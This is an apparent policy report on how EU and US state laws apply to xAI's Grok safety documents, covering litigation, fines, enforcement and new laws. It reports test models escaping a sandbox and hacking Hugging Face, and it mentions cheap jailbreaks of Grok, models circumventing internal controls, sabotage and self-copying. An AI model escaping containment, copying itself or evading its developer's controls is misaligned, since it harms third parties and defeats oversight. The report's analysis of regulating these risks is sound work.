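Information that a company has published can't be a trade secret. xAI told the court in January 2026 that the sources, sizes and cleaning of its datasets were secret. By August it had published a document that lists the kinds of sources it uses, gives a minimum size for each type of data, and mentions deduplication, keyword rules and AI classifiers as cleaning methods. xAI has therefore lost any claim to secrecy at that level of detail, at least for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

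The document also supports California's main response, that a developer can describe its data in general terms without helping rivals. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its reply brief to the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors which data to collect. xAI had published a partial account in Europe at least six weeks earlier, and there is no sign that this harmed the company.

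xAI has a reasonable reply. What it fears is that California will demand more than the EU summary contains, such as the names of datasets or the mixture of sources, and those details are still secret. It may also have left the list of domains out of the EU summary partly for this reason, since publishing the list would have given away much of what it is trying to protect in California. That is speculation, but the omission does fit xAI's position in court.

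The summary may not affect the current appeal, because appeals courts mostly work from the evidence the lower court had, in this case in March. It would matter more if the case went back to Judge Bernal.

### Which arguments could reach SB 53

The suit does not challenge SB 53, and two of its three arguments would not carry over well to that law. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj notes helps protect the law against claims that the state has taken property. AB 2013 has no such allowance. The vagueness argument depends on AB 2013's wording, so a win on that ground would not automatically affect another statute. xAI could also argue that SB 53's undefined phrase "substantially modified" is vague, but it would need a new case.

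Unlike its other arguments, xAI's First Amendment argument applies to almost any law that makes a company publish information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Even a ruling that applied intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for lawsuits that delay such laws.

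Some of SB 53's duties would be easier to challenge in court than others. A model's release date and supported languages are product facts, much like the contents of an AB 2013 summary. The safety framework and catastrophic-risk summaries are easier to challenge because they require a company to publish its own judgements about danger, so they look more like the content-moderation reports in X's case. Confidential reports to the state are probably the hardest to challenge, since Judge Bernal distinguished public disclosure from reporting to the government.

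California would also have better arguments for SB 53 than it has for AB 2013. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than helping consumers compare chatbots, as Hattingh argues. xAI's own arguments against AB 2013 could also help the state. In its motion, xAI criticises AB 2013 because the law "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers", and argues that test results, like those in its model cards, are far more useful to consumers than information about training data. SB 53 requires risk information and test results, so xAI would find it awkward to argue that the public has no use for them.

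xAI is not limiting its campaign to training data. It sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 to block that state's AI Act, again on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*. This makes a later challenge to SB 53 more plausible, although xAI would have to explain why its December 2025 framework told the public that it complied with the law. None of these cases can change what xAI owes under the AI Act.

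## Who can enforce these duties, and what have they done so far?

The European Commission and California's Attorney General can both penalise xAI over its safety documents, but neither has publicly done so. The Commission could fine xAI up to about $560 million if it counts all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, while California's penalties for xAI's apparent shortfalls under SB 53 would total perhaps $7 million to $15 million. Both regulators have concentrated on OpenAI since its models hacked another company during testing, and the Commission is also pressing Anthropic. The public cases against xAI and X mostly concern Grok's sexualised images and rely on other laws.

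### The AI Office's powers

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage informally with providers of general-purpose models. Since then it has been able to compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The table lists the powers described in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, with examples of how the AI Office might use each one on xAI.

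| Power | Possible use on xAI |
|---|---|
| Demand information and documents | Ask for the capability thresholds that the Grok 4.6 card mentions, and the date xAI set them |
| Evaluate a model | Test whether cheap universal jailbreaks still work on Grok 4.6 or 4.7 |
| Require corrective measures | Make xAI add the missing list of crawled websites to its training-data summary |
| Require risk mitigation | Make xAI strengthen its safeguards |
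| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Take a Grok model off the EU market |
| Fine the provider | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office plans to talk to providers before it considers fines. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers when those talks are not enough. A provider that answers questions and fixes its documents might never face a formal case, and outsiders might never learn of the problem. The lack of a public case against xAI is therefore weak evidence that its documents comply.

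Information requests may be the most useful power against a company whose public documents are vague. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so the AI Office could penalise xAI for a misleading answer about its thresholds without having to prove that any Grok model was dangerous.

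On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's runaway agents. The Commission seems unlikely to recall Grok over a missing list of websites, but safeguards that an attacker could defeat for $58 would be a more serious matter.

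*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. xAI put Grok 4.6 on the EU market on 12 August, so the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for that model since that day.

### How large an EU fine could be

The Act bases the cap on turnover in the previous financial year. SpaceX had $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025, and 3% of that is $560 million. The €15 million alternative sets the cap only for providers with turnover below €500 million.

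The Commission might not be able to count all of SpaceX's revenue when setting a fine. The AI Act refers to the provider's turnover, and the provider is a subsidiary, SpaceXAI LLC. In competition cases, the EU usually treats a parent and the companies it controls as one "undertaking" and counts the whole group's turnover. The AI Act's article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't use that term, so xAI could argue for a lower figure.

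If only the former xAI division's revenue counted, the cap would be about $88 million, based on annualized revenue from the second quarter of 2025. The merger may therefore have raised xAI's maximum fine roughly sixfold. The cap on a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue instead. Annualizing the division's revenue from the second quarter of 2026 gives a cap of about $307 million for the division alone.

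An actual fine would probably be much smaller than the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. As a rough guide, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. That decision came two years after the Commission opened proceedings.

### Whether xAI received an information request

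The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. All were "simple" requests, the milder form, but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the name suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

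Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the safety questions covered:

- how developers stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release

xAI would need to give much fuller answers than its June framework does.

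There is no public confirmation that xAI received a request. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. Virkkunen said that some, but not all, developers of the most advanced models had received requests, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received requests about security, but does not mention xAI.

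xAI probably did receive one, if only about copyright. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. That is more companies than have signed any part of the Code, and the Commission had warned non-signatories that they might get more questions. Virkkunen said the copyright requests were for developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions on copyright. xAI had published its summary for Grok 4.5 by then, but several earlier models seem to have none.

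The AI Office would have difficulty singling out xAI over the quality of that summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and gave most summaries a C for transparency. It did criticise xAI for not mentioning child sexual abuse material in the section of its summary on removing illegal content, even though Grok had produced such images months earlier.

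xAI's name has come up in connection with the AI Act before. In October 2025, the Dutch privacy regulator shared findings with the Commission about chatbots that gave election advice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, wrote that the findings appeared to expose early violations of the Act by all three companies. The Commission could not yet enforce those rules, and it is unclear whether it has followed up.

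### The AI Office's priorities and staff

The Commission's later steps have concerned other companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their practices in response. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. If they do, the Commission will have gone from its first requests to a formal case in less than four months.

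Those investigations concern incidents that happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it is doubtful whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A case against xAI would mostly avoid this problem, because its missing summaries and weak safeguards concern models that it has released. A case over a missing document would also be legally simpler, though less urgent.

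Staffing also limits enforcement. A few days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the AI Office would gain 38 more (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). But in late September, the New York Times still put the AI safety unit at about 40 (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Either most of the new staff had not arrived or they had gone to other units.

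About 40 people therefore have to read the answers of more than 30 companies, some of which release models very quickly. xAI released three between July and September. According to Uuk, several civil society groups argued in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs more capacity to check those declarations. They seem right, because without its own tests the AI Office could confirm that xAI had filed a Model Report but would have to take much of its content on trust.

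### What SB 53 violations could cost

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Steptoe, a law firm, gives as examples failing to publish or update a framework, failing to make the required disclosures, and failing to report a critical safety incident. A developer also violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework or makes prohibited false statements.

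SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. One approach is to count each defective document once, because the law penalises failing to publish a "compliant document", and a card that is both late and incomplete is still one document. The Attorney General could instead try to count each failure separately. The table applies both methods to the apparent shortfalls in xAI's documents.

| Apparent shortfall | Counted by document | Counted by failure |
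|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 card: late, no release date | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 card: late or missing | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 card: late, and missing contact details, release date, languages and third-party involvement | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 card: missing contact details and languages | 1 | 2 |
| June 2026 framework: missing outside assessment, internal use and the test for substantial modification | 1 | 3 |
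| No justification found for the June changes | 1 | 1 |
| Claim that Grok 4.6 is below thresholds in the framework | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum penalty | $7 million | $15 million |

Both totals assume that the Attorney General wins on every point, which is unlikely. xAI might show that Grok 4.5 is below the compute threshold, or that the company published a justification somewhere or had internal thresholds. The penalty for a missing email address would also be far less than $1 million.

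A court would probably treat a late card as a single violation, because SB 53 doesn't provide for daily penalties. If each day of delay were a separate violation, the Grok 4.20 card alone, which was probably 29 days late, could cost xAI $29 million.

SpaceX's 2025 revenue came to about $2.1 million an hour, enough to cover the lower total in just over three hours and the higher one in about seven. The EU maximum is 80 times the lower total and 37 times the higher one. xAI has little financial reason to delay a launch until its card is ready. A lawsuit might worry the company more, because the state could demand the training records that show which Grok models exceed the compute threshold.

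### How the Attorney General has acted

Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of OpenAI is the best evidence of how his office approaches frontier developers. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, after announcing a formal investigation of the hack. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

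Bonta's office issued a subpoena about ten weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the hack in July. That is fairly quick, but the hack had an obvious victim, unlike a late model card. Bonta's investigation was also not about the watchdog's February complaint that OpenAI had broken SB 53. xAI's paperwork is therefore probably a low priority unless an incident draws attention to it.

No lawsuit against xAI under SB 53 appears to be public, and one would be hard to miss because it would be among the first under the law. Complaints about xAI and inquiries by Bonta's office are harder to rule out because either could happen in private. Bonta already has reason to pay attention to the company, which is suing him over AB 2013.

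### The cases over Grok's images

The Commission was investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act well before it could enforce the AI Act. It had asked X about Grok's output after concerns about Holocaust denial, and in January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. On 26 January it opened a formal case on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. It also widened an investigation, open since December 2023, into the systems that recommend posts.

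The Grok case was still open in early December 2026, when Vergnolle called it a critical test of the law. Her study finds that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk reports. One of those reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly, which could make any action against a Musk company politically risky.

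In California, Bonta opened an investigation of xAI over the images in January 2026 and then sent it a cease-and-desist letter. This is the most relevant of the image cases because Bonta enforces SB 53, which covers xAI. But he relied on laws against sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and it is unclear how far the investigation has got. Virginia and New Mexico have since sued over the images. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

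None of these cases will decide whether xAI's safety documents comply. The Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build models and does not directly bind them, as the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald argues in a paper that Uuk summarises. A finding against X would show that the platform had failed to assess a risk, but not whether xAI had sent the AI Office an adequate Model Report. Virginia could prove that X misled consumers about image editing without anyone examining what xAI wrote about biological weapons. A win for xAI or X would not show whether xAI had complied with SB 53 either.

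The cases could still produce evidence, such as internal emails, of when xAI first learned of the harm and therefore when the Code's 15-day deadline for an incident report began. The Commission enforces both EU laws, and Böswald recommends that its platform team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. That would help here because X's records on Grok may show what xAI knew about the model.

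### Whistleblowers and complaints

Some of the most important facts about xAI's compliance are known only inside the company. An employee could tell a regulator whether xAI had any thresholds when it wrote the Grok 4.6 card, or whether anyone had formally decided that the model's risks were acceptable.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened three channels for such information: a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. The last could be particularly useful with xAI, because a business customer knows whether xAI gave it the technical information the Act requires and whether its version of Grok has the runtime filters that xAI uses on only some routes. McNeil reports that investigators can also interview a company's staff.

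SB 53 protects whistleblowers more directly. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General. It must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with its directors and officers at least quarterly. xAI dropped its promise of anonymous reporting from the June framework, but the legal duty still applies.

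Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for an injunction and recover their lawyers' fees if they win. Once an employee has made an initial case, the developer has the burden of proof, according to Steptoe. The protection against retaliation is the only part of the law that private parties can enforce in court. A watchdog group that finds a missing model card can only complain to the Attorney General, who may not act.

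The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. If Grok's safety team is still as small as it reportedly was in 2025, very few xAI employees can safely report what they know, and an anonymous report from one of them would be easy to trace.

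## What would new or amended laws require of xAI?

New York's RAISE Act will be the first new law to affect xAI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to describe their safety practices "in detail", a standard xAI's June 2026 framework probably doesn't meet. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Proposals to amend SB 53 followed an OpenAI hack in July 2026, but no amending bill appears to be public. Congress has not overridden the state laws.

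| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect on xAI |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | A more detailed framework, registration, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 | A yearly independent audit |
| Amendments to SB 53 | Proposed | Monitoring of models during training and testing |
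| New definitions for SB 53 | Pending, with recommendations due by 1 January 2027 | Could settle whether Grok 4.5 is a frontier model |
| End of the AI Act's transition period | Enacted, 2 August 2027 | EU documents for Grok 3 and Grok 4 |
| EU safety teams inside AI companies | Proposed by Hungary | Officials on site |
| Federal law overriding state laws | Not enacted | Could remove some or all state duties |

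### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later and that none of these incidents triggered California's law.

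Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into another company's systems usually causes neither. The closest category was deception of the developer. Escaping a sandbox gets around the developer's controls, but it counts only if the model also uses deceptive techniques and demonstrates that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

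The same gap would apply to xAI. It runs hacking tests on Grok models without their usual safeguards, so a similar accident is possible, and xAI might have no duty to report it to California. The EU Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches is broader, but the AI Act may not cover escapes during testing.

### The proposed amendments to SB 53

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company's view that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". According to Constantin, OpenAI wants three changes:

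- The law would cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation.
- Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.
- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models circumventing internal controls.

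The definition of a serious incident is narrow and closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. It would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer, or one that took over outside computers to run copies of itself but accessed no confidential data.

xAI would still have to change its practices. In the June framework it describes monitoring live use of its models but has almost nothing on models inside the company. Under OpenAI's proposal, when xAI had an unreleased model work on its own software, as it did with Grok 4.6, it would have to monitor that work for attempts to reach outside systems.

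Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in 2024 when he vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and later signed a narrower one. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire independent auditors and to be able to shut their models down. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that even SB 53 became weaker in the legislature after industry lobbying.

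None of this is close to becoming law. California's legislature had to pass its bills for the year by 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request. In October, lawmakers questioned AI executives at a committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). A new session opens on 7 December, but an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

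Some changes will come sooner because SB 53 already provides for them. The California Department of Technology's recommendations on definitions are due by 1 January. If the legislature adopted a lower compute threshold, that could end the argument over whether Grok 4.5 needed a transparency report. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General will also publish anonymised yearly reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

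### What New York adds in January 2027

New York's law covers the same companies as SB 53 and copies most of its text, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The Hugging Face hack therefore probably would not have been reportable in New York either. The table compares the three state laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
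| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Required, on a similar model |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The second row shows the most important difference for xAI. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. xAI's best defence in California, that SB 53 requires only a general description, is much weaker in New York. xAI would probably need to expand the thin parts of its June framework, such as capability thresholds and internal governance, and add the topics it leaves out.

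xAI could fix California's problem at the same time, since one framework written to New York's standard would satisfy both laws.

Under the new deadline, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report can be short, since the codified version, New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), requires the same four facts as California's form. xAI published a fairly thorough explanation about three days after pausing Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025, so it should be able to write a few paragraphs in the same time. Recognising an incident quickly is harder, and the June framework doesn't specify who at xAI would decide that one had occurred.

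Like California, New York requires developers to submit regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, but New York developers need the state office's agreement for any schedule other than every three months.

Under a new registration requirement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The statement must identify the developer, its main owners, three contacts and "all names" under which it does business. The company has called itself xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI within a year, so its statement could establish which legal entity accepts responsibility for Grok. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed, so outsiders will be able to check whether xAI has done so.

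The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about ten minutes of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The penalties for defective documents are larger. If in 2027 xAI repeated the seven apparent shortfalls in its Californian documents, New York's maximum would be $19 million, compared with California's $7 million. With fifteen violations, New York's maximum would be $43 million, which is less than one day of SpaceX's revenue, and California's would be $15 million. The New York figures assume that "subsequent" means every violation after the first.

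New York seems to be preparing to use these powers. Its Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

The oversight office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks or share more information after an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul has said that the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That is only an idea so far, and it may need a new law because a kill switch is neither a report nor a publication.

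### Illinois's audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

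xAI is almost certainly covered. The law firm Akerman names it as an example of a developer that must publish a framework in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also defines affiliates by common control, as California does.

Illinois's whistleblower protections and requirement that developers make disclosures to the state begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and regularly send the agency summaries of risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

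The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

An audit could answer several questions that xAI's public documents leave open. An auditor could ask for the record of xAI's formal decision that Grok 4.6's risks were acceptable, and for the thresholds that xAI says the model falls below. If either did not exist, the auditor would have to report that xAI had not followed its framework, or at least that no one could determine whether it had.

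The weakness of Illinois's audit requirement is that xAI writes the standard it is audited against. An audit of the December 2025 framework could have tested its limit on restricted questions, but the June version has no numbers to test. Audits therefore give developers another reason to promise little. To prevent this, Illinois might need to add a requirement like New York's "in detail" or treat an empty framework as a violation in itself.

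### How detailed a framework should be

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, addressed this problem in a November guide to implementing laws like SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Because companies know the most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" and the approach come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

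The guide treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. It doesn't treat SB 53 as finished. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also wants the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (The authors are close to the subject: one has since joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

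A framework is more useful as evidence if it contains claims that someone could check. xAI's June version contains few such claims because it states no thresholds or tiers. For each risk, xAI could state the test it uses, the score that would make it act, and what it would then do. This would disclose little new information, because the Grok 4.6 card already gives the model's scores.

The point about automated research also applies to xAI, which already tests its models on its own engineers' tasks. A framework that addressed the guide's concerns would require xAI to tighten its control over internal use once a model exceeded a set score on that test.

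Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. California requires no audits and has no routine programme for testing models, so in practice much depends on whether the Attorney General opens an investigation. A stronger evaluation system would therefore be more valuable than another section in xAI's framework.

### Changes in the EU

The next fixed EU deadline is 2 August 2027, when the AI Act's transition period for older models ends. xAI will then have to provide a training-data summary and the other required documents for Grok 3 and Grok 4, if it still offers those models. It will also no longer be able to cite the transition period as a reason for not reporting incidents.

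According to Martino Lena, Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. She proposes that, under the next revision of the Code, the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where a developer has to make a value judgement, and that each developer state what it decided at each point and why.

She gives an example from OpenAI, which counted a model's refusals as successes when testing how capable it was. That is a cautious choice about which kind of error to prefer, though it looks like a technical detail. xAI made similar choices when it changed the grading of its honesty test and when it reported hacking results for Grok 4.6 below the strongest reasoning setting. Under her proposal, xAI would have to identify these as decisions and defend them. This would take little work and make it easier to compare xAI with its rivals, although the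 Code would still be voluntary.

### Whether federal law could override the states

Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that President Trump warned states against regulating AI in December 2025, but by June 2026 they were increasingly doing so while Congress had stalled. The administration also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress or a court could free xAI from SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

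Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), and there is no sign that it has since. In July, the news site Forkast described one federal bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, as a discussion draft. States have remained active, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

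All three enacted laws include provisions for a federal standard. In New York, the oversight office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. The developer would still have to send New York copies of its reports, and breaking the federal rule would violate the state law. This option covers only incident reports, so xAI would still need a detailed framework. Forkast noted that there was not yet a federal standard of the kind Illinois would accept.

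### The case against more disclosure duties

The most common objection to these laws is their cost. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, which suggests that developers will have to repeat the same work for several states. Davis Wright Tremaine finds the three laws substantially harmonised and calls them a de facto national standard. The second description is closer for xAI, because California and New York require the same ten framework topics and one model card can serve as a transparency report in both. The additional requirements are an auditor, registration and a share of the New York office's running costs, all of which a company with SpaceX's revenue can afford.

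Compliance costs matter more for models that pose little risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of "frontier" would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. California should take this warning seriously if it lowers the compute threshold to cover models such as Grok 4.5, since a lower threshold could also cover much weaker models.

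The objections about trade secrets and security are weaker against these laws than against AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is fighting in court. New York allows redactions for both reasons if the developer describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Sending accounts of a model's weaknesses to several state agencies still carries some risk, because hackers could attack any of them. Reporting to a single federal body instead would reduce that risk.

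The most serious objection is that the documentation may prove little. The law firm Jones Walker questions whether anyone can verify the safety of AI systems that change so quickly, even with transparency and outside evaluation. Martino Lena argues that a provider can meet the EU's requirements while disclosing very little.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. xAI's experience partly supports this. Its December 2025 assessment of hacking risk was out of date within six months, and a detailed rule written at the same time might have become outdated as quickly. Even poor documents have been useful, because outsiders learned from them that xAI dropped its numerical limits and that its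 later cards omit tests of sabotage.

The most worrying fact about Grok 4.5 is how cheaply an attacker could defeat its safeguards. This came from FAR.AI's tests, not from any document xAI had to publish. None of the three state laws requires independent tests of that kind. An Illinois auditor could confirm that xAI had tested its models against jailbreaks, as xAI promises in its framework, without finding out whether the safeguards work.
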